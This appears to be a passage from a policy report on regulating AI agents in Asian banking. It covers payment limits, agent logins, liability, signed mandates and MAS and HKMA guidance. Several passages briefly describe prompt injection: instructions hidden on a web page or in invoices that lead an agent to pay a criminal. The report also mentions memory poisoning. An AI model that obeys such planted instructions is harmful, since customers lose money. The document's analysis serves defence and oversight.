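Ravi Menon, who ran MAS until the end of 2023 and now chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network, wants banks and wealth managers to set strict limits on what agents do with clients' money. He argues that agents can decide and trade quickly on their own, which creates risks that existing safeguards may not contain (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). In November, he said that a family office that hires an outside portfolio manager doesn't approve every trade, and asked why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager".

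Menon uses the comparison to argue for boundaries, and he accepts that nobody will approve each action. The case for boundaries may be even stronger than his comparison suggests. Unlike a portfolio manager, an agent has no reputation or career to lose, so only its limits hold it back. A portfolio manager also usually makes far fewer than 2,000 decisions a day, so a bad habit does less damage before somebody notices.

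On the other side, Alvin Tan, a Minister of State in Singapore's government, said the country wants guardrails in finance that are proportionate to risk. JPMorganChase takes a similar position in comments to the Financial Stability Board, listing delegated authority, runtime controls, and escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions among the practices it is adopting for agents. The argument is that a tight limit on everything takes up people's attention with harmless payments. If the hypothetical bank cut its limit to S$5,000, and half its payments were larger than that, clerks would have to check 1,000 a day. That would take 50 hours and still miss every wrong payment below S$5,000. The rule on changed account numbers takes 12 minutes on a normal day and would catch nearly all of them.

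That favours limits based on risk, provided the bank doesn't measure risk by amount alone. But the bank can write such limits only for dangers it has thought of, and before the incident nobody there had thought about invoices with two account numbers. Menon's strict limits also work against unforeseen dangers. A cap on the total the agent may send each day to accounts the client has never paid would stop a runaway agent whether the cause was a bad update, a fraudster or something new. The bank should set that cap low and use the cheaper, risk-based rules for the daily work beneath it. It can raise the cap once months of its own error figures justify it.

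## Agents that customers send to the bank

A bank can limit what its own agent does because it built the agent, gave it an account and can switch it off. It doesn't have this control over an agent that a customer has chosen, which may log in to the bank's website with the customer's password.

Companies already sell these agents. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying US$20 a month on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

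Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, told the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November that some people were giving agents the login details of their financial accounts. "I would not advise giving personal agents such access," he said, as quoted in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). Many institutions have no terms or channel for agents, so an agent paying from a bank account has to log in as its owner does. The bank then cannot tell whether the agent has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions, according to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026).

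### A login designed for a person

Suppose a customer in Singapore gives an agent her bank login and asks it to reorder S$180 of printer ink from her usual shop. The agent instead pays a shop with almost the same name.

Supervisors have spent years making it hard for anyone but the customer to log in to an account or move money out of it. In Singapore, MAS's Technology Risk Management Guidelines ask banks to use multi-factor authentication at login, and transaction signing for high-risk steps such as adding a payee, sending a large sum or raising a transfer limit. In transaction signing, the customer's phone or token produces a code that works only for the details of that one transaction, so a thief can't reuse it to pay somebody else. In Hong Kong, the HKMA's module on electronic banking, TM-E-1, calls for two-factor authentication before a high-risk transaction, such as a transfer to someone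 the customer hasn't registered as a payee.

India has the strictest rules. The RBI's 2025 Directions on authentication, in force since 1 April 2026, require two factors for every digital payment, with listed exceptions. For online payments, at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. The factors must be independent, so that stealing one does not weaken the other.

An authentication factor is useful because it is evidence that the customer is present. An agent that has the customer's password and can read her messages holds two factors. If the bank texts or emails her a code, the agent can copy it into the payment page, and the bank's log will show that the customer logged in and confirmed the payment. The bank has formally complied with the rule, but the two factors are no longer independent.

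A code that never leaves the customer's phone is harder for an agent to use. In July 2024, Singapore's major retail banks began dropping one-time passwords at login for customers with a digital token in the bank's app. If the customer has to approve each payment in the app with her face or a PIN, an agent on a remote server can't complete the payment alone. She would see the shop's name before paying, though she might not notice if one letter were wrong.

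Thirty approvals a month are manageable, but approving each payment is impractical when machines pay each other. Suppose a company's sensors bought weather data 500 times a day at two cents a time. At five seconds per approval, someone would spend about 42 minutes a day approving S$10 of purchases.

Banks' fraud controls can also block customers' agents. In 2023 the Singapore bank OCBC began blocking access to its app on phones where it found apps from unofficial sources with risky permissions, because criminals were using such apps to control victims' phones. An agent that operates a banking app on a customer's phone needs much the same permissions. An agent's login from an unfamiliar server abroad also looks like theft. Relaxing these checks for agents would make theft easier, so banks need a separate way for agents to connect.

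Sharing a password also violates the principle of least privilege. The ink order requires only one payment to one shop, but the login lets the agent read years of statements, change the customer's phone number and perhaps apply for a loan.

### Was the payment authorised?

Under the liability rules, a customer normally bears the loss from a payment she authorised. The bank often has to refund an unauthorised payment, depending on how careful she was.

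| Jurisdiction | Main text | When the customer bears an unauthorised loss | If she gave an agent her password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS E-Payments User Protection Guidelines | Her recklessness was the primary cause | The Guidelines ask users not to disclose access codes, so the bank can allege recklessness |
| Hong Kong | Code of Banking Practice, an industry code the HKMA endorses | She acted fraudulently or with gross negligence | The bank can allege gross negligence |
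| India | RBI rules on customer liability, first issued in 2017 | Her negligence caused it, for example by sharing payment credentials | She bears the whole loss until she reports it |

In Singapore, a payment is unauthorised if someone initiates it without the account user's knowledge and consent, but the knowledge can be imputed and the consent implied. The customer would argue that she agreed to pay one shop, not the other. The bank would reply that she wanted an agent to spend S$180 on ink and gave it the means to do so. If she had sent her nephew out with her card and PIN and he had gone into the wrong shop, few people would say the bank should refund her.

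The bank probably has the better argument, because it had no way of knowing which shop she had named. Even if she won that point, she would still face the claim that she was reckless to share her password. She could reply that sharing it was not the primary cause of the loss, since no thief got it and the agent simply confused two names. That reply is reasonable, but it is untested and only S$180 is at stake. She would probably bear the loss on either argument.

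If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and a customer's agent follows them and pays the criminal, the payment looks unauthorised because the customer never agreed to it. That leaves only the question of whether she was careless. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and telecoms companies pay for certain phishing losses if they neglected their duties. But it deals with people who are tricked into typing their details on a fake site, and it is unclear whether it applies when an agent typed them.

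What counts as gross negligence in Hong Kong may change with people's habits. Typing a bank password into someone else's software looks grossly careless when few people do it, but much less so once millions do and banks advertise that their services work with agents. India's rule is less open to interpretation because the RBI lists sharing credentials as an example of negligence.

The customer may still get her money back in other ways. Under MAS's Guidelines, banks should make reasonable efforts to recover money that a customer sent to the wrong recipient. If the agent paid by card, she can dispute the charge when the shop sends nothing or the wrong goods. Neither option helps much if an honest shop delivered the ink.

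Companies have less protection than individuals and sole proprietors, because the MAS Guidelines don't cover them. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract with the bank, which usually makes the company responsible for whatever anyone does with its credentials.

None of these rules cover the company that made the agent, even though the agent made the mistake. A bank supervisor has little power over a software company that is neither a bank nor a bank's supplier. The customer could sue the company, but under subscription terms that the company wrote.

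In his speech, Chia asked, "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Officials have answered this question for some agents. Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said that an institution that deploys AI must answer for what the AI does, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026). Gan Kim Yong, the chairman of MAS, said that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf, according to Chiang's *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime* (2026). These statements cover the bank's payments agent and a contractor's treasury agent, but they leave out the woman buying ink, who is neither an institution nor an enterprise.

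### Showing the bank whose agent it is

MAS's proposed remedy starts with a "Know Your Agent" protocol, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make on new clients. Goh reports that it would inform a bank about:

- who the agent is and whom it represents;
- what authority it has;
- what mandate it operates under;
- where it comes from and how reliable it is.

The bank could then decide what the agent may do and give it a dedicated secure channel.

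Digital signatures are a good way for an agent to prove its identity. The agent's maker could give each agent a secret key, which the agent would use to sign every request. The bank would check the signature against a register and confirm that the customer had linked that agent to her account. She would no longer need to share her password, and she could cut off the agent without having to change the password. The bank could also treat unsigned requests from software as likely attempts at theft.

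Reliability is much harder to certify because the agent's maker can replace the model inside it without changing its name or key. A useful register would have to require a new assessment after each replacement.

Identity also wouldn't have saved the customer her S$180, because the agent that paid the wrong shop was hers.

### A mandate the bank can check

To catch that mistake, the bank needs to know what she asked for. She could tell it directly in a signed mandate, which would work like this:

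1. The agent drafts the terms: one payment to the usual ink shop, up to S$200, by Sunday.
2. The customer reads them in her bank's app and signs with her face or PIN.
3. The bank stores the mandate with the shop's account number, which it already has from her past payments.
4. The agent requests the payment and cites the mandate.
5. The bank compares the payee, amount and date with the mandate, and pays or refuses.

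The payment to the similarly named shop would fail at the last step because the account number differs. The bank can make this check without knowing how the agent works, much as it would check its own agent at runtime.

A wider mandate protects her less. If she signed for "printer ink from any shop, up to S$200", the same payment would pass. The bank also can't see whether the box contains the right cartridges. If she wrote the mandate as an ordinary sentence, such as "get more ink as usual", the bank would need a model to interpret it, and that model could misread it.

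Signed mandates would make losses easier to allocate. The bank could bear losses from payments outside the mandate, because it had the terms and paid anyway, and the customer could bear losses from payments inside it. Both sides would then know in advance who bears a loss, which they don't now. This rule would be hard on a customer who signed a wide mandate without thinking, so the bank should show customers the most they could lose before they sign.

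India already has two schemes of this kind for people and companies. In its e-mandate scheme for recurring payments, the customer authenticates once when she sets up the mandate, and most later payments of up to ₹15,000 need no second factor. The bank must notify her at least 24 hours before each payment so that she can stop it. UPI Circle, which India's instant payment network introduced in 2024, lets a customer authorize another person to pay from her account, up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month. Replacing that person with an agent would require new rules on identity, but the limits could stay the same.

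As with the bank's own agent, a spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. A customer can already cap the total by opening a second account, putting S$300 in it and connecting only that account to the agent. The agent can then lose at most S$300, provided the account has no overdraft and the agent can't top it up.

Singapore also wants to try attaching the limits to the money. Gan spoke of embedding conditions into transactions, and MAS plans tests with tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits held as digital tokens that software can move under set conditions. A company's treasury agent might hold deposits that it can send only to the company's own accounts. The agent could not then send them to a fraudster, even if it were fooled. It also could not use them to pay suppliers, so the company would have to decide how much of its cash to restrict.

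### Project SAGE and Singapore's mission

The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, launched Project SAGE on 2 November 2026. The name stands for Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement (财新网, *香港金管局启动新项目 规管AI代理式金融*, 2026). Its four areas of work are market development, agent identity, interoperability standards, and the legal and regulatory framework (陳, *金管局推SAGE項目推動代理式金融*, 2026). Possible uses include shopping and personal payments, corporate procurement and treasury work, and payments between machines. The HKMA presented these as subjects for study, not as live services (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance*, 2026).

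An expert group with members from finance, technology, professional services and universities supports the project. PwC and the payments company A3A PayTech have joined the group. A3A PayTech wants people and businesses to set the rules, permissions and limits within which agents act, and wants people to stay responsible, according to 信報財經新聞's *交易寶加入金管局代理式金融專家小組* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in agents that make payments, but its position is close to the signed mandate.

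On the same day the HKMA published a discussion paper on banks' own use of agentic AI. In it, the HKMA asks the industry about governance, responsibility, a "Know Your Agent" standard and whether to set up a central register of trusted agents, according to 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026). In October the HKMA had described the idea as a registry of "material" agents, EconoTimes reported. A register of material agents would show the HKMA which of the banks' own agents could do serious damage, while a register of trusted agents could help a bank decide whether to admit a customer's agent.

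Singapore announced its mission on safe agentic transactions on 18 November, as one of three national AI missions for finance. Its aims include common approaches to identity, authority, accountability and interoperability. The next day, Chia announced the "Know Your Agent" protocol, which is part of a new phase of SAFR. Chia also announced a sandbox that MAS will set up with the Future of Finance Institute. In the sandbox's treasury tests, a company would set its agent's mandate, and its bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. In the payment tests, banks and payment firms would verify a customer's agent and apply risk controls before making a payment.

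| | Project SAGE | Singapore's agentic mission |
|---|---|---|
| Uses under study | Shopping, procurement, corporate treasury, payments between machines | Corporate treasury, payment services |
| Exists in early December 2026 | Expert group; separate discussion paper | SAFR white paper, published in July before the mission began |
| Still to come | Sandbox tests, interoperability standards, decisions on a register and an agent standard | Sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute, "Know Your Agent" protocol |

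Neither project has yet produced a protocol that banks can install or a rule for customers on who pays. Singapore's mission against financial crime is further along, since five banks are already pooling transaction data in a trial. Hong Kong's banks have some practical experience with agents, because agentic AI featured in more than 60 per cent of the cases in the second round of the HKMA's generative AI sandbox. However, a bank learns little about recognising other people's agents by testing its own.

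Both supervisors list interoperability among their aims, and the invented bank would benefit if they pursued it together. A contractor with accounts at the bank's Singapore and Hong Kong offices would want one agent to manage its cash. If the two cities' standards were incompatible, the contractor would need two identities for the agent and two signed mandates, and the bank would have to build every check twice. Each office would also see only the agent's spending from its own accounts, so a daily limit of S$100,000 in each city would let the agent spend S$200,000 a day in total.

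## New guidance written for AI

While supervisors work out how to admit customers' agents, they have also written guidance on the AI banks use themselves. In October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on managing AI risk, and the HKMA published a framework for AI in banking. The HKMA then published a discussion paper on agents in November. Most of this guidance isn't binding, and much of it repeats the technology rules. The parts that matter most to the payments bank deal with a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

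### MAS's guidelines on AI risk

MAS published its first principles for AI in finance in 2018, a set of 14 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Linklaters. The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, explain in much more detail how a bank should run its AI. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation.

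Xinhua lists four main MAS expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks across the AI life cycle (from design to retirement), manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that oversight includes a clear risk appetite set by the board and senior management. For the payments agent, a useful risk appetite would be a number, such as how many wrong payments a month the board will accept before it wants the agent stopped.

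MAS covers agents in general terms and doesn't yet have separate expectations for them. In 2027 it will ask the industry what additional guidance on agentic AI would be useful. The result could be a new chapter, a set of examples or little change.

### An inventory of uses, each with a rating

The technology rules already expect a bank to keep an inventory of its software. MAS's AI guidelines add an inventory of where the bank uses AI, and the two can differ a great deal. If a vendor adds a language model to its invoice software without telling the bank, the technology inventory still shows the same product from the same vendor. To keep the AI inventory accurate, the bank has to ask vendors whether their products use AI, and ask again when the products change.

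The bank then rates each use of AI on three dimensions. Impact is the harm the AI could do to the bank, its customers or others. Complexity is how hard the technology is to understand and predict. Reliance is how far the bank lets the AI act without a person.

The payments agent would rate high on impact because it moves clients' money, and high on complexity because nobody can read the rules its model follows. It would rate high on reliance for payments under S$50,000 and lower for the rest, which wait for staff approval.

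Reliance is the most useful of the three because the technology rules have no equivalent. Those rules classify a system by how badly its failure would hurt the bank, so a bank that keeps its old team of clerks in reserve may be able to say that its agent isn't critical. The clerks could take over if the agent stopped, but they wouldn't catch wrong payments that they never look at. A rating for reliance takes that risk into account.

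The agent's rating should also change when its autonomy changes. Suppose the bank raises the limit from S$50,000 to S$200,000. The model and code stay the same, and an engineer could log the change as a minor setting, but most of the 200 payments a day that staff used to approve would now go out without their review. Under the AI guidelines, the bank has a reason to rate the agent again before raising the limit.

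Adding the three ratings together can hide differences that affect which controls a system needs. Suppose a bank scores each dimension from 1 to 3. A simple statistical model that blocks suspicious card payments by itself might score 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance. A language model that drafts loan assessments for a banker might score 3, 3 and 1. Both total 7, but the card model needs a quick way for customers to get a payment unblocked, while the bank using the loan model needs to know whether the banker actually reads the drafts.

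### Controls over the life cycle

The rating determines how strictly the bank applies a set of controls. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes the controls in the November 2025 draft. Six of them apply directly to the payments agent, and while some of these restate the technology rules, others add new requirements.

| Control | Do the technology rules cover it? | What it means for the payments agent |
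|---|---|---|
| Data | Partly: they protect data from theft and loss | The test invoices should resemble the ones clients send now |
| Fairness | No | Errors should not fall mainly on one group of clients |
| Human oversight | Partly: they expect two people for sensitive functions | Reviewers should be able to catch the agent's errors |
| Testing | Yes, before a change | The bank tests accuracy as well as whether the software runs |
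| Cybersecurity | Yes | The bank defends against instructions hidden in invoices |
| Third-party AI | Mostly, through the outsourcing rules | The bank answers for the model even if renting it isn't outsourcing |

Fairness can matter even when an agent only pays invoices. If an agent processes 2,000 invoices a day and misreads two, its overall error rate of 0.1 per cent looks excellent. But suppose 100 of those invoices show the payee's name in a script that the model reads badly, and one of the two errors occurs among them. Clients with such suppliers would then suffer errors 19 times as often as everyone else. A bank would find this only by breaking down its results by type of invoice, which the technology rules do not require.

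The AI guidance also adds to human oversight. Under the technology rules, a bank can satisfy the "never alone" principle by having two people present. A control for overseeing AI also gives a bank reason to consider whether the second person would notice a mistake.

The row on third parties mostly repeats what MAS had already said about outsourcing. Under the accountability for third-party AI that CNA reported, a bank could not argue that classifying its rented model as a subscription frees it from responsibility for the model, but it would gain no new power over the provider.

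### Two years before the controls apply

MAS's draft gave institutions a single 12-month transition, Linklaters reported. The final version is more lenient and phases in the requirements. Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and on risk management systems such as the inventory and ratings, apply from 7 October 2027. Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and on the skills and capacity a bank needs, apply by 7 October 2028.

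The order makes sense because a bank can't apply controls in proportion to risk before it has found and rated its AI. It also means that in the first year a bank could meet every expectation in force by listing its payments agent, rating it high on all three dimensions and leaving it as it is. At 2,000 payments a day and 250 working days a year, the agent will make a million payments between when MAS issued the Guidelines and when the life cycle controls are due.

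In the meantime, the cyber hygiene Notice is still binding on the bank, and the Technology Risk Management Guidelines already cover testing and access. The delay matters most for controls that neither document covers, such as fairness.

Guidance specific to agents may take longer still. MAS took almost 11 months to turn its draft AI guidelines into final ones. If it consults on agents in mid-2027, takes as long to finalise that guidance and allows a one-year transition, the guidance will apply from about mid-2029. Agents will probably have changed a good deal by then, and a bank that waits for the guidance before setting its own limits risks its clients' money.

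### The industry's toolkit

Banks can draw on the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which MAS published on 20 March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners produced it under Project MindForge. The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and emerging agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

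The main part of the toolkit is an Operationalisation Handbook, supplemented by case studies from participating firms. The toolkit also includes a shorter Executive Handbook. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes the four sections of the Operationalisation Handbook: scope and oversight, risk management (finding uses of AI, rating them and building the inventory), life cycle management, and the skills and infrastructure a firm needs. Four days after the toolkit came out, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI.

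The toolkit is advice from firms to other firms, so a bank that ignores it does not break any rule. It is aligned with the draft guidelines, which MAS finalized more than six months later, so a bank that built its process around the handbook should compare it with the final text. The July white paper SAFR builds on the toolkit by adding checks at the moment an agent acts.

A Singapore bank with one payments agent now has at least eight documents to read: three Notices (on technology risk, cyber hygiene and outsourcing), three sets of guidelines (on technology risk, outsourcing and AI), the MindForge handbook and SAFR. Several of them call for a list. A sensible approach is to keep one record of the agent, with the facts needed for every list, and to produce each list from it, because lists kept separately would soon disagree.

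### Hong Kong's framework and discussion paper

In 2019 the HKMA sent banks' chief executives 12 principles on AI and stressed that the board and senior management remain accountable for AI-driven decisions, according to Asian Private Banker's *HKMA stresses senior management accountability for AI-driven decisions*. In August 2024 it added principles for generative AI that deals with consumers, including that customers should be able to opt out of it, according to Shen in the South China Morning Post.

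On 15 October 2026 the HKMA published its "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust) framework. Arthur Yuen, its deputy chief executive, called the move from generative to agentic AI an important new stage in banking innovation. He said the framework gives banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly, through clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight, according to 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*. His description sounds like guidance, although Compliance Week's headline, *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026), calls the framework "rules".

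The three words, accountability, resilience and trust, closely match guidance banks already had. The 2019 letter covered accountability, and module OR-2 is about resilience. Trust is the least familiar to a technology department, since a bank can have named managers and working backups and still treat customers in ways they can't understand or challenge.

The November discussion paper addresses that last problem for agents, but it has the weakest legal status of the texts covered here. *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, Contestability's published response, says the discussion paper sets out preliminary views, creates no new obligations, and neither modifies nor interprets existing ones. So a bank can't cite the discussion paper to show what TM-G-1 means, and an HKMA examiner shouldn't.

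The HKMA proposes four things in it that affect customers or the people who supervise an agent:

- telling customers when an agent is involved;
- giving them human help and a human review;
- keeping human oversight meaningful;
- making an agent's actions traceable.

Traceability and oversight build on existing expectations about logs and the separation of duties. Disclosure and human review on request go beyond the technology modules, which deal with the bank's systems and barely cover what a customer may ask for. The paper also raises the "Know Your Agent" standard and the central register, which the HKMA is pursuing alongside Project SAGE.

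### When a customer disagrees with an agent

Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas who wrote the *Contestability* response, thinks the HKMA should go further on human review. Her proposed test is whether someone affected by an agent's action can identify the main reason for it, investigate that reason in some practical way, and get a reasoned answer from a person who can act on it.

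Thornhill gives two versions of an invented loan application. Mei Lau earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract for services, and the loan requires HK$30,000 of eligible income. The bank's agent refuses her application without human approval.

In one case, the agent has mistaken the contract payments for transfers between Mei's own accounts. Mei can see from the refusal which category the agent left out, and can say what the payments really are. A reviewer reads the statements and the contract, corrects the mistake without needing to look inside the model, and withdraws that ground for refusal. The bank still has to decide on the loan.

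In the other version, the agent is right. The bank excludes income from contracts that the payer can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's payer can end hers with 30. She accepts this but asks why such a contract should count for nothing. The reviewer has no documented reason for the rule, so he asks the people who own the policy instead of making up a plausible one. Meanwhile, he records that the refusal stands and that Mei's objection is still open.

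The distinction is useful because "human review" usually means checking whether the machine followed the rule. A reviewer who can only do that will tell Mei that the calculation is correct, which she already knew. Thornhill asks the bank to say who can explain its policy and who can change it, but not to change the policy itself. She reports no trial of her proposal at a bank and no measure of its cost, and a lender with thousands of refusals a week would want both before agreeing.

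The test fits loans better than payments. When the payments agent sends S$12,400 to the wrong account, the client wants the money back and doesn't need an explanation, because the error is plain from the invoice. The unpaid supplier isn't the bank's customer, and nothing in the HKMA's proposals, as the response describes them, gives the supplier anyone to ask.

Contestability would matter for payments when the bank's controls hold one back. A contractor whose urgent payment is held will want to know why. If the bank says that the account number differs from the one used last time, an honest client can resolve the matter quickly, but a fraudster who has taken over the client's login learns which check to avoid. Banks already face this problem when they block a card. A reasonable compromise is for the bank to phone the client on a number it already has and give the reason then, rather than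 on screen.

### Thirty-six trials and the smaller banks

Hong Kong has done more than most places to let banks experiment under supervision. After the first cohort of its generative AI sandbox finished, HKMA (2025) sent banks a report on practical lessons about preparing data, adapting models, evaluating their output and monitoring them. HSBC used the sandbox to test turning text into sign language for deaf customers and detecting deepfake photographs and altered documents during identity checks.

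In March 2026, Hong Kong's financial regulators launched a wider sandbox for banking, securities, insurance and pensions that offers participants guidance, technical support and computing power, according to the law firm Timothy Loh LLP. At the end of August, Hong Kong selected 36 use cases for its agentic AI sandbox. Thirty financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test them in areas including risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*).

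Trials like these show whether an agent can do its job and where it gets stuck. They are worse at showing how it fails under attack, because fraudsters don't take part, and even worse at measuring rare errors.

Lai (2026) reported in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry mostly sees the HKMA's discussion paper as supportive, but that smaller banks could struggle to govern the models.

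Part of the difficulty is that small banks take much longer to collect enough invoices for testing. The hypothetical bank collects 30,000 invoices, enough to test for an error rate of one in 10,000, in 15 days. A small bank that pays 100 invoices a day needs 300 working days, well over a year, and by then the provider will probably have replaced the model. Proportionality doesn't help much, because an unpaid supplier is just as badly off whatever the size of the bank.

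Unlike a large bank, a small bank can cheaply keep a person on every payment and use the agent only to fill in the form. At three minutes each, a clerk can check all 100 invoices in five hours. This would save less money, but the bank wouldn't need to prove that the agent almost never errs. Small banks that want to automate more will need to share test results, and the sandbox would be a natural place to do it. For instance, a supervisor could publish a common set of difficult invoices with the results for each version of each model.

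### Guidance elsewhere in Asia

Other supervisors in Asia have written less about agents, and they differ on whether AI needs its own rules at all.

| Jurisdiction | Main text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Report of the FREE-AI committee, set up by the RBI | August 2025 | Recommendations |
| Malaysia | BNM discussion paper on AI in the financial sector | August 2025 | Discussion only |
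| Japan | Financial Services Agency's AI discussion paper | March 2025 | Discussion only |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, covering all industries | In force January 2026 | Binding |
| Indonesia | Financial Services Authority's guide to AI governance for banks | April 2025 | Guideline |
| Mainland China | Measures on data security at banks and insurers | December 2024 | Binding |

India's committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI set out seven principles and 26 recommendations, including a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of AI systems, and tests in which staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The RBI surveyed 612 institutions for the report and found that only about a fifth were using or developing AI. The committee therefore worried about too little AI as well as too much, and one of its principles is to favor innovation over restraint.

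The committee's most unusual proposal, made alongside a reporting system for AI incidents, was that the RBI should go easier on a first mistake by an institution that had taken proper precautions. This could encourage honest reports, but the RBI would need to define what counts as the same mistake. For example, if two model updates caused two different misreadings, a bank could claim that each was a first mistake.

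In November 2025 India's IT ministry adapted the seven principles for its national AI guidelines. Banks are still waiting for most of the detail. A committee's recommendations don't bind anyone until the RBI puts them in a Direction. The Directions that replaced the old technology rules in July 2026 cover cybersecurity and technology risk in general.

In Malaysia, by contrast, BNM said in its discussion paper that it considered the existing framework adequate for the time being because its technology policy is technology-neutral and focuses on outcomes, according to the law firm HHQ. It also asked whether industry-led guidelines should complement its own expectations. Three months later it revised the technology policy itself, but a Malaysian bank's duties on agents still come from those general rules, which have gaps.

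Japan's Financial Services Agency also said that existing law covers most of the issues AI raises. It warned that a bank that avoids AI may serve its customers worse in the long run. Indonesia's regulator chose to write a guide for banks that covers the AI life cycle, much as MAS does, and supplements its binding IT regulation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, but it is aimed at decisions about people. It imposes extra duties, including human oversight and explanation, on "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Mei Lau's lender would have these duties in South Korea. The payments agent probably wouldn't, because paying an invoice doesn't involve judging anyone's rights.

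The measures in mainland China come closest to addressing the payments agent's problem, although they are formally about data security. A bank that uses AI in its business has to monitor the results of automated processing in real time, prepare an alternative in case it withdraws the AI, and rehearse its response to security threats. The invented bank went three days without this kind of monitoring, which tracks results rather than uptime. The measures don't specify which results to monitor, so a Chinese bank could still monitor the wrong ones.

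### Questions no supervisor has settled

Supervisors have now named most of the ways an agent can go wrong. According to *Response to Consultation*, a comment by the fraud specialist Stephen T, the Financial Stability Board's consultation report on sound practices for AI in finance lists unauthorised actions, erroneous actions, data breaches, disruption to connected systems, limits on oversight and memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in an agent's memory. The technology rules cover data breaches and disruption at length, unauthorised actions briefly, and errors by a system that has permission to act barely at all.

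Proving who authorised an action remains difficult. An access log shows that the payments agent's account released a payment, but not that the client's invoice was genuine, that the agent followed its mandate, or that the manager who signed the mandate would have approved this payment. Each of these points needs its own record, and no supervisor in Asia has yet said what would count as sufficient proof.

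Agents that create other agents make this worse. Bidun Group pointed out to the Financial Stability Board that in software development, a lead agent often starts many sub-agents for one task, and each may exist for only seconds or minutes. The Board's report applies least privilege to sub-agents, but Bidun Group argues that governance will often need to cover a whole "delegation tree", not a single agent. It accepts that such designs are still new in regulated finance.

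Listing every sub-agent in the inventory would be impractical. If the payments agent started one for each invoice, the bank would have 500,000 new entries a year, nearly all for programs that no longer existed. The bank would do better to register the lead agent and the template for its sub-agents, with fixed conditions: no sub-agent may have a permission that its parent lacks, each expires with its task, and all their payments count towards one shared limit. Without the shared limit, 20 sub-agents with a limit of S$50,000 each could send S$1 million for one invoice.

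A bank also still can't be sure whether a provider's silent update counts as a change, or wrong answers as a system failure.

### Principles or specific duties

MAS said respondents to its consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA told MAS in January that it strongly backed the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting stability, consumers and markets. Fintech News Singapore reported that Gan Kim Yong said MAS chose principles so that institutions can apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves.

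British banks have made the plainest case for delaying guidance on agents. In its *Response to call for views* (2025), UK Finance lists areas where existing principles are unclear when applied to agents, including liability, definitions, human oversight and explanation, but asks regulators to hold discussions instead of issuing guidance for now. These positions are consistent. If nobody knows how agents will work in two years, early guidance could entrench the wrong practice, and banks would then build systems to satisfy it.

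The technology rules give some support to this view. The RBI's precise ban on manual intervention in data does not cover an agent that rewrites the same data, and MAS's equally precise limit on downtime penalises a bank for stopping a faulty agent. Least privilege, a broad principle, applies to agents without rewording.

But MAS has also tried principles for ordinary software, and they weren't enough. Poor change management caused incidents despite the 2021 Guidelines, and MAS now proposes to make much of their content binding. Some banks managed changes poorly even though they knew what MAS expected and had every reason to do it. Principles would probably not work better for AI, which is newer to banks and whose errors are harder to see.

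Principles also let each bank rate its own agents, and a team with a launch date will find reasons to score reliance too low. Principles are harder for small banks to apply than for large ones, because each bank has to turn "proportionate" into a procedure, and one with two people in model risk would often prefer specific rules.

The argument for specific duties is strongest where an agent can do something that the bank can't easily undo. A duty can specify what the bank must achieve without naming a technique. For example, MAS could require banks to test each new version of a model on their own recent cases before it can release customers' money. This rule would apply to any kind of model and would have stopped the invented incident. The payments bank would have to run a few hundred old invoices through the new version. It would also need its provider to agree to a fixed version or advance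 notice of changes, and it could tell the provider that it needs this to comply.

Principles are probably enough for agents that draft letters or summarise files, where a person sees the result before anything happens. MAS can use the 2027 consultation to decide which agents need more than that, and by then it should have results from SAFR's users and its own sandbox to inform the decision.

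## Western model risk rules compared

A duty to test each new version of a model before it can move money would be new to Singapore's technology rules, but the idea is familiar to American banks. Since 2011, US supervisors have expected banks to test the statistical models they use to score loans and value securities, because any model may be wrong. Under this practice, called model risk management, a bank lists its models, has independent staff test them, and monitors them in use.

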